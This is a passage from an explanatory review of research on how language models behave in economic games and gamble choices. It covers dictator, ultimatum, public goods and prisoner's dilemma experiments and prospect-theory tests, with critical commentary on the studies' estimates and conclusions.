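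As player A, eight of the ten models gave between 44% and 54% of the pot, well above the human average. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference, and asking for a rationale moved the average by at most about 6 percentage points.

Cook and colleagues attribute the differences between columns to perspective. That seems right for the first two columns, where the incentives are identical. Mistral Small 3.1 gave 44% to Player B but only 16% to the user. If sycophancy alone explained how these models split the money, we would expect the user to get more than Player B.

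The advisor version also adds that Player A's objective is "to get the highest possible number of points". Offers near zero are therefore just correct advice, and Scout and the two Mistral Small models gave it. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and the older Mistral model still recommended about half. A fair-minded player might share her own money, but an advisor whose client wants the most points has no reason to recommend giving half away. These three models may have misunderstood the game or ignored the stated goal, and either explanation makes it doubtful that their other equal splits show a preference for equality.

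Gemma 3 offered nothing in every version. This is the right choice for a selfish dictator, but the model's explanation relied on the recipient accepting the offer. That reasoning belongs to the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, and there it would call for a small positive offer.

Llama 4 Maverick was the other mostly selfish model, though it gave the user about 20%. Scout, which is several times smaller, usually split equally. Leng and Yuan found that larger models were also more self-interested among earlier Llama models, but less self-interested among GPT and Mistral models.

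A more extreme case is DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, by Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), it almost always gave nothing, at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. However, it may have been following advice in the prompt that a proposer "should offer the minimum possible amount" to leave with as much money as possible.

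### How strong is the aversion to inequality?

Cook and colleagues then fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the offers, with random noise of size λ added to the utility of each possible offer. They report the results as logarithms, which the table converts to plain numbers. The table also uses Fehr and Schmidt's labels, because Cook and colleagues swap α and β.

| Model | Penalty for having more (β) | Penalty for having less (α) | Noise (λ) |
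|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |

Gemma 3 is missing because its offers never varied, so the researchers could not fit the noise.

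Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick, and presumably Gemma, is more averse to inequality than people are. They compare the models with human values of 0.42 and 0.49, which they credit to Nunnari and Pozzi. Apparently because of the reversed labels, they compare the models' penalty for having more with 0.42, which is Nunnari and Pozzi's average for having less. The matching human figure is 0.29. The 0.49 matches neither of the main averages in either version of the meta-analysis. With the right pairing, Phi 4's penalty for having more is about five times the human average, not three and a half times, and its penalty for having less is about four times.

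Taken literally, a β of 1.48 implies that Phi 4 would destroy the whole pot rather than keep it. Keeping it would give a utility of 1 − 1.48 = −0.48, compared with zero if nobody received anything. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of β above 1 to avoid this strange implication. Nobody has tested whether Phi 4 would make that choice.

There is a good reason not to take them literally. Without noise, a dictator who always splits equally reveals only that her β is above one half. Values of 0.6 and 6 predict the same offer. Her α could be almost anything, because she never chooses to be behind. Cook and colleagues try to get more information from the spread of offers around one half. Comparing any offer *p* with an equal split gives

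U(p) − U(½) = −(2β − 1)(½ − p) if p is below one half

U(p) − U(½) = −(1 + 2α)(p − ½) if p is above one half

The chance of each offer depends on these differences divided by λ. The formula has three unknowns, but only two quantities can be estimated from the offers, (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. Phi 4's estimates (β = 1.48, α = 1.82, λ = 0.31) therefore predict the same distribution of offers as β = 0.99, α = 0.66 and λ = 0.16. If α can't be negative, any β above about 0.71 fits Phi 4's offers equally well, given a suitable α and λ. The small standard errors that Cook and colleagues report don't solve this problem, because resampling the same offers can't separate the three unknowns.

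Most of these models behave as if their penalty for having more than the other person is above one half, but the results give only this lower bound. The human average is below one half, so the penalty is probably larger in these models than in people, but the "five times" figure is not a measurement.

### Fairness, altruism or a round number

Experiments on people can pin the penalties down by changing the price of giving. Suppose that the experimenter multiplies whatever the dictator gives by *m*. A dictator with a strong enough dislike of inequality gives a share *g* that makes the payoffs equal:

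1 − g = mg, so g = 1/(1 + m)

A giver who wants equal payoffs gives 25% if gifts are tripled, because that leaves both players with three quarters of the original pot. If gifts are halved, she gives two thirds. An altruist who cares about the recipient's payoff, or about the total, gives more when the multiplier is higher. Someone who gives half because it is the obvious answer, which economists call a focal point, gives half at any multiplier.

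Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, used this method to check Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker's finding that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half, which Brookins and DeBacker had interpreted as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai found the same tendency, but when they varied the multiplier, GPT-3.5's gifts seemed to reflect a focal point rather than a concern for fairness. This fits with its behaviour in the budget experiments of Chen and colleagues, where it divided points in much the same way whatever the points bought. GPT-4o did respond to the multiplier in a way that suggested a motive, but altruism explained its choices better than inequality aversion did. So two models from the same company can both split a pot equally and still respond differently when the multiplier changes. Nobody seems to have run this test on the models in Cook and colleagues' study, where it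 would also have solved the problem of the missing information.

GPT-4o's result agrees with earlier work that covered several games at once. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues published a comparison of ChatGPT with a large human sample in the journal *PNAS*. They found that ChatGPT behaved as if it maximised an average of its own payoff and its partner's. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, extended the comparison to five companies' chatbots and used the same utility function:

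U = [b · (own payoff)ʳ + (1 − b) · (partner's payoff)ʳ]^(1/r)

The value of *b* ranges from 0 for a purely selfless player to 1 for a purely selfish one. The researchers tried values of *b* in steps of 0.1 and measured how far the actual choices fell short of the best choice for each value. Across six games, the best fit was 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people. The difference is not sharp, because in the simpler version of the formula, with r = 1, three of the five chatbots fit about equally well at 0.5 and 0.6.

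With r = 1 and b = 0.5, the chatbot cares only about the total, which never changes in a dictator game, so the formula makes no prediction there. The researchers also used r = ½, which makes a very small payoff for either player especially unattractive. The best gift then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = ((1 − b)/b)²

A *b* of 0.5 implies an equal split, and a *b* of 0.6 implies giving 31%, close to the 28% that people give on average. The match must be partly luck, since the 0.6 comes from six games and summarises a population in which many people give nothing. Still, the comparison shows how a modest difference in *b* could separate the typical chatbot's giving from the average person's.

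Some models give away more than half, which the Fehr-Schmidt formula can explain only if the player enjoys being behind. Einwiller and colleagues asked eight models to divide money, using ten neutral wordings of the question. They also varied the amount, the unit (dollars, bitcoin, litres of water, kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions placed before a conversation. Most models centred on an equal split across these variations. When they departed from it, they usually gave more, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 (70B) often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 (7B) noticeably tended to keep more for itself.

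Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 gave close to half under all of these changes. Gemini's giving varied much more. It gave a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one, and it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". A system prompt taken from DeepSeek's own chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. A preference about money would be unlikely to depend on whether a currency's name is abbreviated. Claude and DeepSeek's results are more consistent with a stable preference, but they would be just as steady if the models chose half only because it is a focal point.

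### Changing the offer

If models recognise the dictator game from the research literature, their offers may partly repeat what it reports, so Cook and colleagues disguised the game. In one version, the user has some Japanese yen and can either exchange them at full value or sell them to an acquaintance at a discount of *p*. In another, a landlord can cut a tenant's rent, although a new tenant would pay the full amount. In a third, a currency trader can sell a position below the market price. In each case, the most profitable choice is still to give nothing.

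When the game was disguised, offers generally fell and the written reasoning mentioned the research literature less. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the currency versions, but some other models still recommended concessions. When the user was selling yen to an acquaintance, Phi 4 recommended a discount of about 53%. OLMo 2 recommended 39%, or 17% when it had to give a rationale. Gemma 3, which never gave anything in the plain game, proposed a rent cut of 12 to 13%.

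Cook and colleagues suggest that the disguises work partly by increasing social distance, which makes people less generous too. Their data give this little support, since the discounts for a best friend and an acquaintance buying the yen differed by about 2 percentage points or less in every model. Alternatively, the models may have answered with whatever seems customary in each setting, as modest rent reductions are common and discounts on foreign exchange are tiny. A person would probably do the same, so the lower offers do not prove that the original generosity was fake. Phi 4's advice to sell yen at half price is harder to defend, since almost nobody would do that for an acquaintance. It looks more like a tendency to answer "half" when asked to choose a proportion.

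Persona prompts had little effect on most models. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans as personas and collected about 25,000 answers per model. The persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% in any of the six other models. With a persona, Gemma usually gave something, though often less than the other models did. In the other models, the persona changed the explanation more than the offer. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, still gave 45%, but now described this as "a practical approach that aligns with my professional values". Real people's offers in this game vary widely from person to person, so personas like these would not reproduce the human mixture of keepers and sharers.

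The most direct intervention bypasses the prompt. A steering vector, which Cook and colleagues call a control vector, is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They recorded the internal activity for each prompt, took the difference Δ, and added a multiple of it at each step of the model's computation:

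new input to step k = old input + sΔ

A positive *s* pushes towards self-interest and a negative *s* towards fairness. (*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar pairs, with a "generous" and a "selfish" decision maker, to study the internal features involved.)

Cook and colleagues built the vector using only the currency-trading version. It changed offers only slightly in that version, probably because most were already near zero. It had a large effect in the plain dictator game, where strong positive values moved offers towards zero and negative values moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to share, though only at extreme strengths. The vector carried over to a game with different wording, so it must capture something more general than how to price currency. Vectors for patience and risk were less reliable when the same models had to decide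 whether to accept a job offer or wait for a better one.

This is better evidence than any fitted penalty that selfish and fair answers differ inside the models, but it doesn't show that the models use the same direction when nobody is steering them. Steering a model towards fairness can produce an equal split, but the unsteered model may have split equally in another way, such as by treating half as the obvious answer.

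## Bargaining and cooperation

In the dictator game, a chooser only has to decide what she wants. When the other player can refuse, repay or retaliate, she also has to predict what that player will do. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the trust game, where a sender may hand over money because she is generous or because she expects to get it back. Researchers need extra information to tell the two motives apart.

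### Two unknowns in one offer

Suppose that a proposer in the ultimatum game offers a share *p* and believes that the responder will accept with probability A(p). Since a refusal pays nothing, her expected utility is

EU(p) = A(p) · U(1 − p, p)

If she is purely selfish, U is 1 − p. Suppose she thinks the smallest share the responder would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some limit *t*. Then A(p) is p/t for offers up to *t*, and her expected payoff is p(1 − p)/t, which rises until *p* reaches one half. Offering more than *t* only gives money away, so she offers *t* as long as it is no more than half. She offers 10% if *t* is 10%, makes the typical human offer of 40% if *t* is 40%, and offers half, as an egalitarian would, if *t* is 50%.

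The responder has an easier problem, because she moves last and has nothing to predict. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, accepting a share *p* below one half gives her p − α(1 − 2p), and refusing gives her zero. She accepts if

p ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

The parameter α measures how much a person dislikes having less than the other person. With an α of 0.47, the average in Nunnari and Pozzi's revised meta-analysis, the smallest share a responder would accept is about 24%, which is roughly where people start to reject offers. A responder's minimum can therefore be used to estimate α, while a dictator's choices provide almost no information about it.

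### Six models in both roles

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models what they would offer and what they would accept. The sum to be divided was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and each player was either a human or an AI. The model decided for itself when the proposer was an AI, and advised a user who had to make the offer when the proposer was a human. The researchers ran each combination at least 50 times, without personas, and discarded answers that were incomplete or didn't add up.

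The table shows averages across all settings. The last column converts each minimum into the α that would produce it.

| | Average offer | Minimum acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral v0.2 (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
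| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |
| People | slightly over 40% | about 20–30% | 0.3–0.8 |

GPT-5 mini plays close to the selfish solution in both roles. Llama 3.3's average offer is almost the same as the human average, but it combines very different offers. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the model offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and recommended offering about 20% when it advised a user.

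Four of the six models would accept less than people do. This is surprising after the dictator game, where most models seemed to dislike inequality more than people do. A model that gives generously and accepts almost anything in return doesn't fit Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that α ≥ β, and seems to defer to the other player. The two sets of models only partly overlap, so this comparison is loose. People also offer more than they would insist on receiving, but the gap is much wider in Llama 3.3.

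When Llama 3.3 had $10 to split with another AI, it offered about $9.17 and kept 83 cents. The smallest offer it accepts averages about 10% of the total, though the estimate is 2.4% when both players are AIs. If it expected the other AI to behave as it would itself, an offer of $1 should have been enough, leaving it with $9.

Caution can't justify this offer, because an equal split would leave the model with $5 if the other AI accepted it. Keeping 83 cents is better only if the chance of acceptance is below 17%. A dislike of inequality can't justify the offer either, because the model ends up with about a twelfth of the money. The remaining explanations are extreme altruism towards another AI or a failure to work out what the offer meant. The model recommended much lower offers to users, which suggests that it could work out a more profitable one.

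Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the best available payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that people reject offers below 25% and that AI responders reject offers below the tested model's own average minimum. On these assumptions, Llama 3.3 gave up 96% of that payoff when it played for itself against an AI.

This measure combines losses from offering too much with losses from offering too little. GPT-5 mini gave up 8% when it played for itself against an AI, but 96% when it advised a user who was playing against an AI. Its offers when advising averaged about 1%, so generosity can't explain the larger loss. The offers apparently fell a fraction of a percentage point below its own very low minimum, which the calculation counts as a total loss.

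GPT-5 mini's 92% loss when it advised a user bargaining with another person is more worrying. It recommended offers of about 3 or 4%, which most people would refuse. That advice would maximise the user's earnings only if the responder cared only about money. Here the model may differ from a person in how it predicts responders will behave, even if both aim to maximise earnings.

The models' written rationales are mostly about avoiding rejection. They often mentioned fairness, but usually as a way to get the offer accepted. In one case, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, because the AI would likely accept and the user would still get something. In other cases, models described the game as zero-sum, although a refusal leaves both sides with nothing, or recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although this game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig warn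 that such explanations don't show that a model reached its offer by coherent optimisation. The $9 offer supports this warning, since it leaves the user only $1 better off than a rejection would. They suspect that training on human feedback made the models too accommodating, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Taking away the right to refuse

Having the same chooser play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game separates generosity from caution more directly. Polachek and colleagues did this with ten models, using the instructions from an ultimatum experiment that Andersen and colleagues published in 2011. That experiment took place in villages in northeast India, where low wages made very large stakes affordable. The sums ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local pay. As the sum rose, the average offer fell from 24.2% of the total to 17.4%, 14.4% and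 then 12.1%, and responders became less likely to reject low offers.

Even the offers at the smallest stakes were well below the usual 40%. Andersen and colleagues had worded the instructions to encourage low offers, explaining that a responder who wanted money should accept any positive amount. The experiment had 916 participants, but only 24 proposers divided the largest sum, so the average for that sum is the least certain.

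Five of the ten models offered more when the responder could refuse than when it could not: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. (The paper's list of software versions has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in place of two of these.) GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally offered less when the responder could refuse. GPT-4, for example, gave away 48 to 50% as a dictator, whose offer cannot be refused, but offered only 17 to 32% as a proposer, whose offer can be.

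Polachek and colleagues may be too harsh in concluding that these five models don't understand the strategic difference between the games. Both prompts included advice to offer as little as possible, but the ultimatum prompt contained a longer argument for doing so, including the claim that the responder should accept any offer. A model that accepted this argument had no strategic reason to offer more in the ultimatum game, and the argument's greater length may have persuaded it to offer less. Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game, so there is no evidence of how people would have responded to the two prompts.

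The effect of the stakes was also erratic. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily, from 5.9% at 20 rupees to 0.1% at 20,000. Opus 4.1 offered 23%, 37%, 8% and 14% as the sum rose through four levels over the same range. Offers that stayed the same at all stakes would differ from those of the Indian villagers but not necessarily from those of people in general, since Larney and colleagues' meta-analysis found that stakes had almost no effect in this game. Opus 4.1's offers fit neither human result. Araujo and Uhlig, who used simpler prompts, found a more regular pattern. As the sum rose, offers fell in four of their models, rose in Gemma 3, and stayed about the same in GPT-5 mini.

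Small changes in wording had large effects. Polachek and colleagues began every prompt by telling the model to respond as if it were human. Repeating this instruction near the end raised ultimatum offers by about 30 percentage points in Kimi K1.5 and 21 in Opus 4.1, but lowered them by 7 in Sonnet 4.5.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests how such a prompt could influence its beliefs. In two published examples with 20 rupees at stake, the reasoning cited people's tendency to reject offers below about 20%, then noted that the instructions favoured an offer of one rupee. The model went back and forth before settling on five rupees, but more often it offered one. If the reasoning reflects how the model decided, its offer depended partly on whether it relied on remembered research or on the prompt's description of the responder.

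### Free-riding among copies of a model

When players meet repeatedly, they can also influence each other's later choices. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed seven copies of one model in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. In one group, members could also pay to reward or punish each other.

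If all seven copies join the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor. But each player earns 12 tokens more if everyone contributes all their tokens than if nobody contributes.

Four models without a reasoning mode (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3) contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average. They never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. People averaged 18.3 tokens in the 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues that inspired the design. OpenAI's reasoning models cooperated less. o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode 69% of the time, while o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode 51% of the time.

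Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability can undermine cooperation, but their results for o3-mini are less clear. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased from low to medium to high, contrary to their conclusion. This is the study's only comparison that changes the amount of reasoning while keeping the model the same. Free-riding fell from 7% to 0%, then rose to 30%. The high setting had only one run because of its cost, so the increase in contributions could be chance.

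The models' explanations differed too. In one round, o1-mini wrote that others had been contributing around 10 tokens and that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Llama 3.3 justified a full contribution by saying it would benefit the group project and might influence others. Models with and without a reasoning mode had to justify each decision in writing, so the contrast is between models trained to reason at length before answering and models without that training.

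### Generous and extortionate partners

Ou and colleagues had already found that models from late 2023 seemed to react almost randomly to earlier moves in the trust game. They had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play the game against themselves, and compared the results with those of 82 women in an earlier experiment. The models sent about as much as people did in a single round, but differed more from people in how much they returned and how they played over several rounds.

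Newer models respond to a partner much more consistently. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 2.

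The models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner. A generous partner rewarded cooperation and was lenient towards defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating, but often exploited it. The partners also varied in reputation and facial expression.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% of the time with extortionate ones. Three older models without a reasoning mode (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated with generous partners about 74% of the time. People's choices depended much less on the partner's strategy. Setting aside the effects of the other factors, the partner's strategy accounted for 18% of the variation in human cooperation, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 and 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

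The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game reward different behaviour, so these results don't necessarily contradict the public goods study. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector faces a single partner who can respond directly to the defection. Sustained cooperation earns 5 points per round and mutual defection earns 3, so even a selfish player has a good reason to cooperate with a generous partner.

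In the public goods game, the benefit of a contribution spreads across the group. The contributor loses about 0.77 of each token and recovers it only if her contribution leads the others to add about 3.4 tokens in total. A selfish player who looks ahead could therefore cooperate in de Melo and colleagues' game and free-ride in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. The partners also differed, in that a generous script remains generous, while seven copies of an uncooperative model give each other little reason to cooperate. Given these differences, and because the studies used different generations of models, their results need not conflict.

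The last round of the prisoner's dilemma is a better test of preferences than earlier rounds because a player's choice can no longer affect how the partner acts later. Defecting earns 7 points instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the partner defects, so a selfish player would defect even if she were certain that her partner would cooperate. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3 usually cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. About half of the people facing generous partners cooperated.

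De Melo and colleagues asked the models how likely the partner was to cooperate, so they could compare beliefs with choices. When the partner had a good reputation and cooperative expressions, GPT-5.2 rated that likelihood at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, then defected in all ten runs. Claude 4.6 rated it at 0.98 and cooperated in all ten. This small difference in beliefs can't easily explain opposite choices, so the models seem to follow different rules once cooperation is no longer to their advantage. In utility terms, Claude 4.6 acts as if it values returning a partner's cooperation, while GPT-5.2 acts as if it values only points. Neither model alone reproduces the human mixture of cooperation and defection.

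It remains unclear how much of this is due to reasoning mode because, as de Melo and colleagues point out, their older and newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. They included a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. The reasoning models always cooperated, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. Since defecting in this game reduces a player's own payoff, the older models' defections can't all have been selfish.

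Even with less time to reason, the newer models did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models follow a game's incentives more closely, which can make them more or less cooperative depending on the game and the model. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would need to switch it on and off in the same model, with enough runs at each setting.

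### How rational do they expect others to be?

Generosity plays no part in the guessing game, so it gives a clearer view of what players expect from each other. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, picks 33. If she expects them to have worked that out too, she picks 22. After *k* steps of this reasoning, the guess is

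50 × (2/3)ᵏ

This approaches zero, the standard solution if everyone is perfectly rational and expects everyone else to be.

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play 16 versions of the game from earlier human experiments, 50 times each. In one version, from a 1995 study by Rosemarie Nagel, undergraduates had guessed 36.7 on average. When told they were playing against undergraduates, the models averaged 22.2 (GPT-4o mini), 22.0 (GPT-4o), 16.2 (Claude Sonnet 4), 14.9 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 2.8 (Llama 4 Maverick). Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do.

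But a lower guess isn't necessarily better. Two-thirds of the students' average was 24.5, so GPT-4o mini guessed only about 2 too low, while Llama guessed about 22 too low. The average student guessed 12 too high. When the target was half of the average, the students' guesses made it 13.5, and Claude came closest with 12.7. Most of the models judged the students better than the students judged each other, but Llama greatly overestimated them.

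All five models guessed lower against conference audiences than against first-year students, and lower against people with high scores on a test of reflective thinking. Human guesses differ between these groups in the same direction. But the prompt told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so it may have been playing the part of an expert or a student as well as predicting how one would guess.

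With two players, there is no need to predict the other player's guess. Two-thirds of the average is always below the midpoint of the two guesses, unless both are zero, so the lower guess is always closer to the target and a player who picks zero can't lose. In an earlier experiment, 10% of students and 37% of a conference audience chose zero in this version. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and it classified none of the 500 answers as explaining why zero is always safe. Yet Llama averaged 0.88 against the conference audience, so it must have chosen zero nearly every time.

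Some models reason further ahead than people, but *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that its agents reasoned only zero to one step ahead, fewer than people did in earlier experiments. Model size may be part of the explanation. When Alekseenko and colleagues had older Llama models play Nagel's game, the average guess was 42.5 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 17.7 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

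In a paid three-player experiment, *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people guessed lower against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people. Participants said they did so because they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. The versions used, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had both picked 50, so participants had overestimated them. Participants lost nothing by this, because any guess below 50 would have beaten both models.

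People don't always adjust in this way. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) held tournaments in which more than 200 people divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, trying to win more states than each opponent. Any fixed plan loses to some other plan, so players should benefit from considering who else is playing. People hardly changed their plans when language models joined, and still took all of the top ten places.

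## Risk, losses and waiting

Choices between gambles, or between money now and money later, involve only one player, so they don't depend on fairness or on guessing what someone else will do. Economists have long had formulas for both kinds of choice. The evidence on language models looks contradictory, though. One large study found that more advanced models make more of the mistakes about risk that people are known for. Another found that a model in reasoning mode comes close to maximising its average winnings.

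### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. In the older account, expected utility theory, a person judges a gamble by the total wealth it could leave her with. In prospect theory, she judges each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what she has now. The value of an outcome *x* is

v(x) = x^ρ if x is a gain

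v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ if x is a loss

If ρ is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A decision-maker then prefers a sure $500 to an even chance of $1,000, but prefers an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. The loss-aversion parameter λ measures how much more weight losses get than equal gains.

People also seem to distort probabilities. A common formula for this, from Drazen Prelec, replaces a probability *p* with the weight

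w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a)

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the weight equals the probability. With *a* at 0.65, a fairly typical estimate for people, a 1% chance gets a weight of 6.7% and a 90% chance gets only 79%. Overweighting small chances can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

Now suppose that a coin flip wins $12 or loses $10. If ρ is 1 and there is no distortion of probabilities, the gamble is worth

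½ × 12 − λ × ½ × 10 = 6 − 5λ

With a λ of 1, this comes to +1, so the person accepts. With a λ of 2, it comes to −4, so she refuses. With that λ, she would want a possible win of at least $20 to take the bet.

Researchers disagree about how large λ is in people. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 in 1992, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues put the average just under 2. But Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart reported in 2015 that loss aversion disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range, and reversed when losses covered a wider range than gains. Other researchers have disputed their analysis.

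### Textbook questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. Each model answered each question 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the typical mistake in the original experiments) or neither.

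One question, taken from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts. In the first, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final wealth, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cared only about final wealth would answer them the same way. In the 1979 experiment, 84% of people chose the certain gain in the first part, but 69% chose the gamble in the second.

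The table shows how often the leading model from each company gave the human-like answer to each preference question. Narrow framing means judging one decision separately from the rest of one's money, and ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown ones.

| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling on losses but not gains | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
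| Loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Probability weighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Narrow framing | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Ambiguity aversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

These four models were 27 percentage points more likely than the previous generation to give the human-like answer to a preference question, and 41 points more likely to give the rational answer to a belief question. Bini and colleagues conclude that as models become larger or more advanced, their preferences become more human-like and their beliefs more rational.

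The conclusion about beliefs is convincing, since those questions have correct answers and better models get more of them right. The conclusion about preferences is less convincing because it depends on six questions, and the four leading models disagree on four of them. No model ever showed human probability weighting, and only two showed loss aversion. The comparison by size is also imprecise because it treats GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, although OpenAI released GPT-4o a year later and it scored slightly higher on a standard knowledge test.

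A model can also be called "more human-like" when its behaviour has moved only slightly towards that of people. In another task, models looked at 1,000 stock charts and decided how much to invest in each. In an earlier experiment, people had invested more when the most eye-catching daily returns were good. The smaller models from OpenAI and Google invested slightly less in such stocks. This tendency was weaker in the two companies' larger models, but Claude 3 Opus was the only model that clearly invested more in them.

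Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by only about 4 percentage points. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the shorter instruction, this lowered the share of rational answers to the three prospect-theory questions by 29 points and raised the share of human-like answers by 20. Including the human pattern in the prompt may have influenced the models' answers despite the warning.

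### Gambles with reasoning mode on

Tak and colleagues studied mainly Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that can answer with or without reasoning mode. They generated gambles from a grid of numbers instead of famous examples. Each prompt offered a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a 30 to 70% chance of a larger sum. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff, was 5 to 15% above or below the sure sum.

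With reasoning on, the model switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble became worth more on average. Its estimated ρ was close to 1, and its probability weights were close to the true probabilities. With reasoning off, several models' choices barely depended on expected value.

To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered coin flips with gains *G* and losses *L* of $5 to $14, and fitted the equation

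log odds of accepting = c + gG − hL

The estimate of λ is h/g. If an extra dollar of possible loss lowers the log odds twice as much as an extra dollar of gain raises them, λ is 2. In Qwen3-4B with reasoning on, λ was about 1, so the model would accept the $12 and $10 coin flip above. With reasoning off, some models seemed more willing to accept a bet as the possible loss grew, which no sensible λ can describe.

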